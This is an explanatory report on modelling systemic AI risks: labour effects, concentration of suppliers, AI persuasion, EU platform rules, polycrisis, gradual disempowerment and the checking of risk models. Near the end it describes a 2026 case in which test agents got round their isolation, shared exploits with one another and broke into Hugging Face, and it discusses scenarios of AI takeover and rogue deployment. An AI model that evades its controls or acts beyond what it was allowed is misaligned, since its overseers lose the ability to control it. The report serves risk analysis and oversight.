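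Each explanation implies a different pattern. If high interest rates caused the gap, it should narrow when borrowing becomes cheaper and be widest in industries that depend on borrowed money. If AI caused it, the gap should grow with adoption, and heavy users of AI should recruit fewer beginners than light users in the same industry. Analysts should look for these patterns before attributing the whole 19 per cent to AI. A government may not need to wait for the answer before helping young people find work, but it does need to wait before deciding whether to tax automation.

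### Who controls the suppliers

Experts in the Delphi survey of AI risks rated power centralisation among the five most severe. A driver map for it contains loops, because a company that gains power can use it to gain more:

- cost of developing AI → fewer suppliers → more dependent customers → higher profits → more spending by the leading suppliers → higher cost of competing with them
- higher profits → more political influence → weaker rules on mergers and prices → fewer suppliers

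The FSB's description of the AI supply chain is relevant to the first loop. It divides the chain into computer chips, cloud computing, training data, large pre-trained models and the applications that people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. Some of these companies also sell models that run best on their own equipment, and may set prices that discourage customers from using rivals' products. A bank that buys AI from three companies may still depend on a single cloud provider if all three use it.

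Other drivers weaken the loop. The FSB expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make it easier for new suppliers to enter the market. Reasoning models, which solve a problem in several steps, typically build on existing models and so cost less to develop. But they use more computing power for each answer, which may favour companies that own data centres.

Borrowing in 2026 is a partial test of the claim that high costs keep competitors out. World Journal reports that the $305 billion of bonds from the largest data-centre companies would make up about 8 per cent of all bonds issued that year by companies with good credit ratings. Few newcomers could raise money on that scale. But the borrowing could also reflect fierce competition among several companies trying to outbuild one another, which could push prices and profits down. Analysts would learn more about competition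 from suppliers' profit margins and the number of customers who switch each year.

None of this tests the second loop, because market share doesn't show whether a company can persuade a government to change a law. More direct indicators include how many public services depend on a single supplier to keep running, and how often officials drop a proposed rule after a supplier objects. The second would require judging why officials changed their minds.

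Bales adds that power can concentrate in countries as well as companies, since developers in the United States and China build most of the advanced models. A European government might support a national AI company to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, but this could leave its citizens with a single domestic supplier. An analyst has to specify whose power over whom is at issue before deciding whether such a measure reduces the risk.

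A remedy for one risk can also increase another. Open-weight models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but World Journal reports that the Bank of England worries about how easily users can remove the models' safeguards, which could help attackers.

### From cheap persuasion to harm

Researchers have measured some links between AI-written persuasion and harm to a democracy, but others rest on assumptions.

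| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces persuasive messages cheaply | Experiments that compare AI with people | Measured |
| Someone uses it to deceive the public | Known campaigns and incidents | Cases recorded, total unknown |
| The messages reach people who might change their minds | Platforms' data on views and clicks | Partly measured, mostly by platforms |
| People change how they vote or whom they trust | Studies of past campaigns | Little effect found so far |
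| Elections or rights suffer lasting damage | Historical comparisons | Assumed |

The first link has become stronger. In a paper finished in February 2025, Bales judged AI-written text roughly as persuasive as text by people. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because people in experiments often report a change of opinion without having to give anything up.

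Giving money to a charity is different from changing a vote. People in an experiment have also agreed to pay attention, whereas most voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot. Suppose 10 million people vote, 2 per cent of them have a long conversation with the chatbot, and 1 in 50 of those change their vote as a result. The chatbot would then change 4,000 votes. One three times as persuasive would change 12,000, while an equally persuasive one that reached 20 per cent of voters would change 40,000. A rival party's chatbot might cancel much of the effect.

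Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, and that researchers don't yet know how much tailoring messages to individuals helps. This record is reassuring about past tools, but it is weaker evidence about systems that hold long conversations, which earlier campaigns could not afford to offer to millions of people.

An attack chain can describe a single campaign with a known sponsor, target and election, but not a general loss of trust. Voters who doubt every recording of a politician may dismiss a genuine recording of a bribe. That harm would come from people knowing what AI can do, so it could occur even if nobody produced a successful fake.

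Harm to rights can build up in a similar way. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a widely used language model with a consistent bias, whose errors spread into hiring, lending and online content moderation. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer could be assessed by the same model at the next employer and then at the bank. Each decision might look minor to the organisation that makes it, and only someone who followed the applicant would see the total effect.

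### What large platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the platforms on which much persuasive content spreads. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four categories of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues list these as illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, risks to public debate and elections, and harm to children and public well-being.

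The Act requires platforms to assess their risks at least once a year, considering severity and probability, and to undergo an independent audit. It doesn't specify a unit of harm or a method of calculation, so a platform can describe a risk to elections without estimating how many voters it affects. The auditor can check whether the platform followed its own method, but will find it harder to tell whether another method would have given a different result.

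Hacker and colleagues review several criticisms of these rules. The Act has no core definition of systemic risk, which makes it flexible but leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. It is also unclear whether the assessment should cover a whole platform, its system for recommending posts or its advertising. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe another difficulty, the "convergence problem", in which lawyers, engineers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, leaving regulators no principled way to choose between them.

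Even so, Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The AI Act ties the term to the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. A smaller model built into a popular platform could spread false claims just as widely. For an election, the AI Act applies to some developers at the first link of the pathway, and the Digital Services Act applies to large platforms at the third. Neither law requires anyone to estimate the whole pathway. A small chatbot service that persuades people in private conversations may fall outside both sets of duties.

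### How separate harms could become a catastrophe

Some researchers argue that harms like these could together destroy humanity's long-term prospects, even if none could alone. Bales calls one version of this a polycrisis, and divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and gives no probabilities.

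He argues that these harms could interact by weakening society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust officials, much as Covid's peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to act. False information could stop citizens from agreeing on what the problem is.

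An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four crises would each cost $10 billion if a government could give them its full attention. Each additional crisis takes away a fifth of its capacity, and halving its capacity doubles the cost of a crisis. With all four under way, the government has 40 per cent of its capacity for each, so each costs $25 billion and the total is $100 billion instead of $40 billion. The result depends on these assumptions, though. If the crises came one after another and officials learned enough from each to cut the cost of the next by a fifth, the total would be about $30 billion.

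Bales sees three ways for a polycrisis to become permanent. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody could remove them. Competition could lead organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which might serve narrow interests or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. Or AI systems could take over by force. Bales argues that AI systems could be less capable and less power-hungry and still take over a society that was divided and had already given them much of its power. If this is right, estimates of the chance of a takeover should not assume that today's institutions will still be in place.

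Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's resilience until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 10, and a decade of cyber attacks, lost trust and economic disruption reduces this to 5. A shock of size 6, which it would once have survived, now overwhelms it. Investigators who looked only at the final shock would miss the main cause, which was the earlier loss of resilience.

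*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without a shock or an obvious series of harms. It argues that these systems serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions could keep working while having less reason to respond to human wishes. Each replacement might be sensible for the organisation that made it, and people might notice that they had lost influence only when they tried to use it. Losses could also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer needed many workers used their wealth to weaken labour laws.

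### Objections

Bales chooses to focus mainly on what could go wrong. He acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, and that AI could strengthen governments and cyber defence. An argument that covers only the harmful interactions can show that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is. Analysts would need to estimate both harmful and helpful interactions to work out a probability, and hardly any of them have been measured.

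The claim that great harm would become permanent is also weakly supported. Societies have recovered from depressions, wars and epidemics, sometimes several at once. A slow harm gives people time to notice it and vote for a remedy or change course. Defenders of the accumulation arguments can reply that these harms damage the means of recovery, such as elections, courts and a free press. The disagreement is then about whether these institutions would weaken faster than people could use them to fix the problem.

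A more specific objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that many governments already provide for people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, because those people have votes and legal rights. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison because they can pay their bills without taxing most citizens. Several are autocracies, but Norway, which built strong institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions can outlast governments' dependence on their citizens, which helped to create them. It doesn't show that they would if people lost their economic role in nearly every country at once.

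Making every AI system obey its user would not by itself solve a problem that arises from what all the users do together. Critics can argue that well-designed AI would prevent the problem, since an assistant that served its user's interests would warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. But the same assistant might advise each company to automate before its rivals did, and be right from that company's point of view.

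Analysts can monitor whether people are keeping the ability to change course before these disputes are settled. The banking regulator, for example, could ask each bank to process its payments for one day a year without its main AI supplier, and to record what stopped and how many staff still knew how to do the work. If the exercise became harder every year, the bank would be losing its ability to stop using the supplier, even if the supplier had never failed.

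## Checking the analysis and recognising when its assumptions fail

Flood forecasters can check their models against records of past floods, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop did not settle what evidence would be good enough in place of such records. Analysts can still check parts of a model, although each check catches only some kinds of error.

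### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The regulator's analysts apply this to their estimate that callers with cloned voices will cost firms $168 million a year, using invented ranges for the inputs. The call-back rule costs $60 million and prevents 60 per cent of losses, so it pays for itself only if losses exceed $100 million. The analysts hold the chance that nobody stops the payment at 0.25, because the rule changes it.

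| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Yearly loss | Can it reverse the decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 300 | 200–450 | $112–252 million | No |
| Calls per group | 200 | 20–900 | $17–756 million | Yes |
| Caller reaches a clerk who can pay | 0.8 | 0.6–0.9 | $126–189 million | No |
| Clerk orders the payment | 0.35 | 0.10–0.80 | $48–384 million | Yes |
| Loss per theft | $40,000 | $25,000–60,000 | $105–252 million | No |

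The analysts should study the calls and the clerks first, but they can't ignore the other inputs. If the number of groups, the chance of reaching a clerk and the loss per theft are all at the low end of their ranges, the yearly loss is $52.5 million and the rule costs more than it saves, which analysts will miss if they change only one input at a time.

Sensitivity analysis tests the numbers in a model but not its structure. Varying these five inputs would not reveal that careless firms tend to fail at two steps at once, or that the list of scenarios is incomplete.

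Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. The regulator's analysts had concluded that extra calls contributed most to the rise in losses, accounting for 53 per cent of it. If they use the answer of the expert who expects 900 calls per group, extra calls account for 70 per cent. If they use the answer of the expert who expects 60, extra calls account for only 13 per cent and the callers' higher success rate for 59 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on which expert is right, and the regulator shouldn't use it as a reason to neglect better voice detection. Even if the order were the same for every expert, it could still be wrong, because they could all be making the same mistake.

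### Testing on smaller events

Analysts can test a model of a large harm on smaller events of the same kind, but this tests only the steps that the small and large events share. Suppose banks that share voice-checking software recorded 40 faults in ten years, each confined to one bank, and the model predicted 38. The match is good, but a disaster requires a fault that spreads to every bank. If 1 fault in 1,000 spreads, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 96 per cent. If 1 in 100 spreads, it is 67 per cent. The record hardly distinguishes between these rates, yet at four faults a year and $8 billion per disaster, the expected loss is about $32 million a year at the lower rate and $320 million at the higher.

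Experiments can also test individual steps. Murray and colleagues want to record their predictions before trials of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, so that nobody can adjust the model afterwards to fit the results. They also look for predictions that security companies could check. For example, one of their models predicts that fairly skilled criminals will each carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can do every task in BountyBench, and the team expects the increase to be large enough for these companies to notice. But AI's abilities will keep changing while the companies count attacks, so it will be hard to attribute an increase to any one level of ability.

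### Why models can agree on the safeguard

Two models can disagree about the total loss and still rank safeguards the same way, because an error that multiplies every loss by the same amount does not change the ranking. Suppose the call-back rule prevents 60 per cent of losses and a police operation prevents 50 per cent, for the same cost. If the yearly loss is $168 million, the rule saves $101 million and the police operation $84 million. If the yearly loss is $1.04 billion, they save $624 million and $520 million. The regulator can prefer the rule to the police operation without knowing which total is right, but it needs the total to decide whether the rule is worth its cost.

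The ranking can also change if the models differ on the step where a safeguard acts, which is why the two models of careless and careful firms favoured different measures when the regulator compared a voluntary call-back rule with staff training. Analysts therefore learn more from models with different structures than from several versions of one model with slightly different numbers. If such models favour the same safeguard, the choice doesn't depend on the assumptions on which they differ.

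### A reviewer and three false numbers

These checks depend on people who can recognise a wrong number. Murray and colleagues' reviewer did this when he objected to the three falsified probabilities among the twelve he reviewed. The table shows the most likely value for each of the three steps, which are part of a ransomware attack on a small firm.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
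|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs code on the firm's computers | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested about 60% |
| Attacker gains an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Attacker collects the firm's files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer was right about the direction of every error, but some of his objections were mild. The chance of completing the first two steps is 35 per cent with the original values and 76.5 per cent with the false ones. Analysts who responded to "a little high" by taking a few points off each value would have kept most of that error.

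He also knew that some values might be false, which probably made him more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer. Murray and colleagues don't report what he thought of the other nine probabilities. If he also called most of those too high, his objections to the false ones carry little information.

Even without these problems, three successes are weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of errors would catch all three about once in 20 attempts. If ten reviewers each caught all three, analysts could be fairly confident that such reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of errors of this size. A better test would use several reviewers, give them no warning, include smaller errors and count how often they object to genuine values.

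The experiment also can't show that the original values were right. Murray and colleagues marked the evidence for all three as weak. The reviewer's objections show that his beliefs were closer to the team's estimates than to the false ones, but he and the team may have learned from the same incomplete reports.

### When a probability expires

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date as people respond to each other. Suppose the call-back rule cuts the chance that nobody stops a payment from 0.25 to 0.10. Fraudsters then learn to get round it, and the chance rises by 5 per cent a month until it is back at 0.25, after about 19 months. A model that keeps the probability at 0.10 predicts that the rule will save $101 million every year. With the rising probability, the rule saves $79 million in the first year but only $16 million in the second, which is less than its cost of $60 million.

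Banks can also adapt, for instance by changing how they confirm a customer's identity, so the chance could fall instead. The analysts can't know which side will learn faster, but they can avoid reusing the first year's figure for the second.

Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them and the analysts' confidence in them. For the call-back rule, one entry might be "fraudsters can't answer the bank's call". After a theft in which a fraudster did answer it, the analysts would know which number to estimate again. Workshop participants generally thought that events like this, or the release of a much more capable model, should prompt an update, and that a fixed timetable was not enough by itself. They also worried that the people who model risks and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up.

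### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone on difficult cybersecurity tasks, without internet access. They got round these controls, exchanged messages and looked for solutions to the tasks on other companies' systems. No one had told them to attack anyone. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

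The table sorts the main contributing conditions by determinant. It compares them with the cyber scenarios that SaferAI published in December 2025, in which people carry out the attacks with AI's help.

| Determinant | Contributing condition | In SaferAI's scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model could find and exploit security flaws | Yes, as help for a human attacker |
| Hazard | Training had reinforced some cheating, and agents rarely gave up | No |
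| Hazard | Agents on separate tasks shared their discoveries | No |
| Exposure | Once the isolation failed, agents could reach outside companies | Partly: outside companies are targets, but of people |
| Vulnerability | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face had security flaws | Yes, within the steps of an attack |
| Response | OpenAI used weaker safeguards in tests than in its products | No |
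| Response | Staff saw early signs, but the people leading the July response did not know what they meant | No |

Some of these conditions could go under another heading. For example, an analyst could call weak safeguards in a test a driver of the hazard, because they make the model more dangerous. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. An assessment of only hazard or only vulnerability would have missed about half of the explanation.

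The scenarios include the model's technical ability and the victims' weaknesses but omit most of what the developer did. Murray and colleagues had expected new scenarios, such as attacks by AI agents themselves, to be a small part of the risk over twelve months, and the break-in happened about seven months later. One incident doesn't disprove a claim about shares of the total risk, and OpenAI reports that the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. But the incident does show that a developer should not have left the scenario out when assessing its own tests.

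Other published work came closer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) notes that OpenAI's safety framework already listed undermining safeguards among the risks it tracked. Early in 2026, METR assessed agents that four AI developers, including OpenAI, were using internally. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not to make them highly robust against shutdown. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that someone had foreseen the general type of event. Still, a warning that an event is plausible is less useful than a pathway that shows which safeguard would fail.

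The earlier models were least useful for analysing the response. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and had reached the internet. When a service the agents used failed in early July, the people handling the incident did not understand what the failure meant. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had found new ways round the controls. An event tree with a fixed probability that "isolation holds" would have treated the repair as a return to normal. Questions about who receives which information, like those in STPA, might have revealed that the staff who could stop the tests lacked information that their colleagues had.

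The incident also shows why assessing a single agent isn't enough. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its test environment. The chance that at least one escapes is about 70 per cent. If that agent can share its method with the others, their chance of escaping is no longer 1 in 1,000 each.

This analysis is easier now than it would have been in June, because investigators found the conditions in the table by working back from a known break-in. Many of those conditions may also have been present in tests where nothing went wrong. Comparing tasks gives better evidence. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. This is a good reason to treat apparently impossible tasks as a driver.

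Zanotti and colleagues warn that even a good analysis after an incident covers only the uses and misuses it examined, and the next harm may come from one it did not, so they recommend continuous assessment. For example, stronger isolation for cybersecurity tests would not necessarily help with an agent that a company has deliberately connected to the internet to do its accounts.

### What developers publish

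Developers' public documents seldom contain enough information for this kind of check. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

Meta scored 41 per cent on risk modelling and xAI 31 per cent, while the other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta's framework describes scenarios that could lead to each catastrophic outcome, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. None of the twelve companies published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so outsiders can't backtest the companies' estimates or compare them. The companies scored 10 per cent or less on ways to discover kinds of risk they hadn't already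 listed.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may have detailed models that it keeps private, or may ignore the ones it describes. Stelling and colleagues also don't judge whether a process works well. xAI came second for risk modelling but last, with 5 per cent, for measures to reduce risk.

The raters have their own interests, since they work for SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling and, as they disclose, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a reader can check them. The ranking also depends on what the raters count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The scores are also dated, since they don't cover Anthropic's rewritten policy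 of February 2026.

### What an independent review needs

The reviews of the Hugging Face incident show how much outsiders can check. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

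Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July. Most of the warning signs came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that OpenAI missed several of them or failed to act. Evidence about how OpenAI responded to these signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI is also the main source of evidence for the claim in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. To test that claim, an outside reviewer would need to run those safeguards on records of the agents' behaviour.

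A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation* argued against calling the review independent, because OpenAI could remove passages and refuse the reviewers access in future. METR's statement about redactions addresses the first objection but not the second, since a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if the company never asks for a change.

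To reduce this pressure, participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that developers could build the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators could then challenge it with their own information. They also suggested that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also want research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer could not choose a sympathetic one.

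Reviewers also need records to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Companies may hesitate to record events that could be used against them, so workshop participants proposed legal protection for those that report in good faith. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects reports airlines were reluctant to give directly to regulators.

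Publishing an analysis in full can help attackers if it describes an attack pathway in detail. The participants preferred to publish general findings and share the details with trusted technical bodies. A reviewer with access to those details could look for the following signs that a model's assumptions no longer hold.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are independent | Failures cluster in the same firms or at the same time | Model the shared cause |
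| The scenarios cover most of the risk | Real cases match none of them | Add scenarios, and treat the total as a lower bound |
| Dividing the pathway into many steps doesn't distort the total | A direct estimate of the whole differs greatly from the product of the steps | Ask separate groups for each estimate, and report both |
| The probabilities are still current | Someone gets round a safeguard, or a developer releases a much more capable model | Estimate the affected steps again, without waiting for the next scheduled update |
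| Small events show how large ones happen | The large event requires a step that has never occurred in the small ones | Give that step its own range, and show how it changes the total |
| A person directs every attack | An AI system causes harm that nobody requested | Add the AI system as an actor |
| Copies of an AI system act separately | One copy uses another's discovery | Estimate the risk for the whole group |
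| Tests show everything the AI system can do | It does better in use, or after testers give it more time | Add a safety margin, and include the chance that tests miss an ability |
| Safeguards are the same everywhere | Staff switch some off for testing or internal use | Model each setting separately |
| Warnings reach someone who can act on them | Investigators find that staff noticed the problem weeks earlier | Add a reporting step, and test it with drills |
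| Reviewers notice wrong numbers | They accept planted errors, or object to genuine values just as often | Use more reviewers, and don't warn them about the errors |
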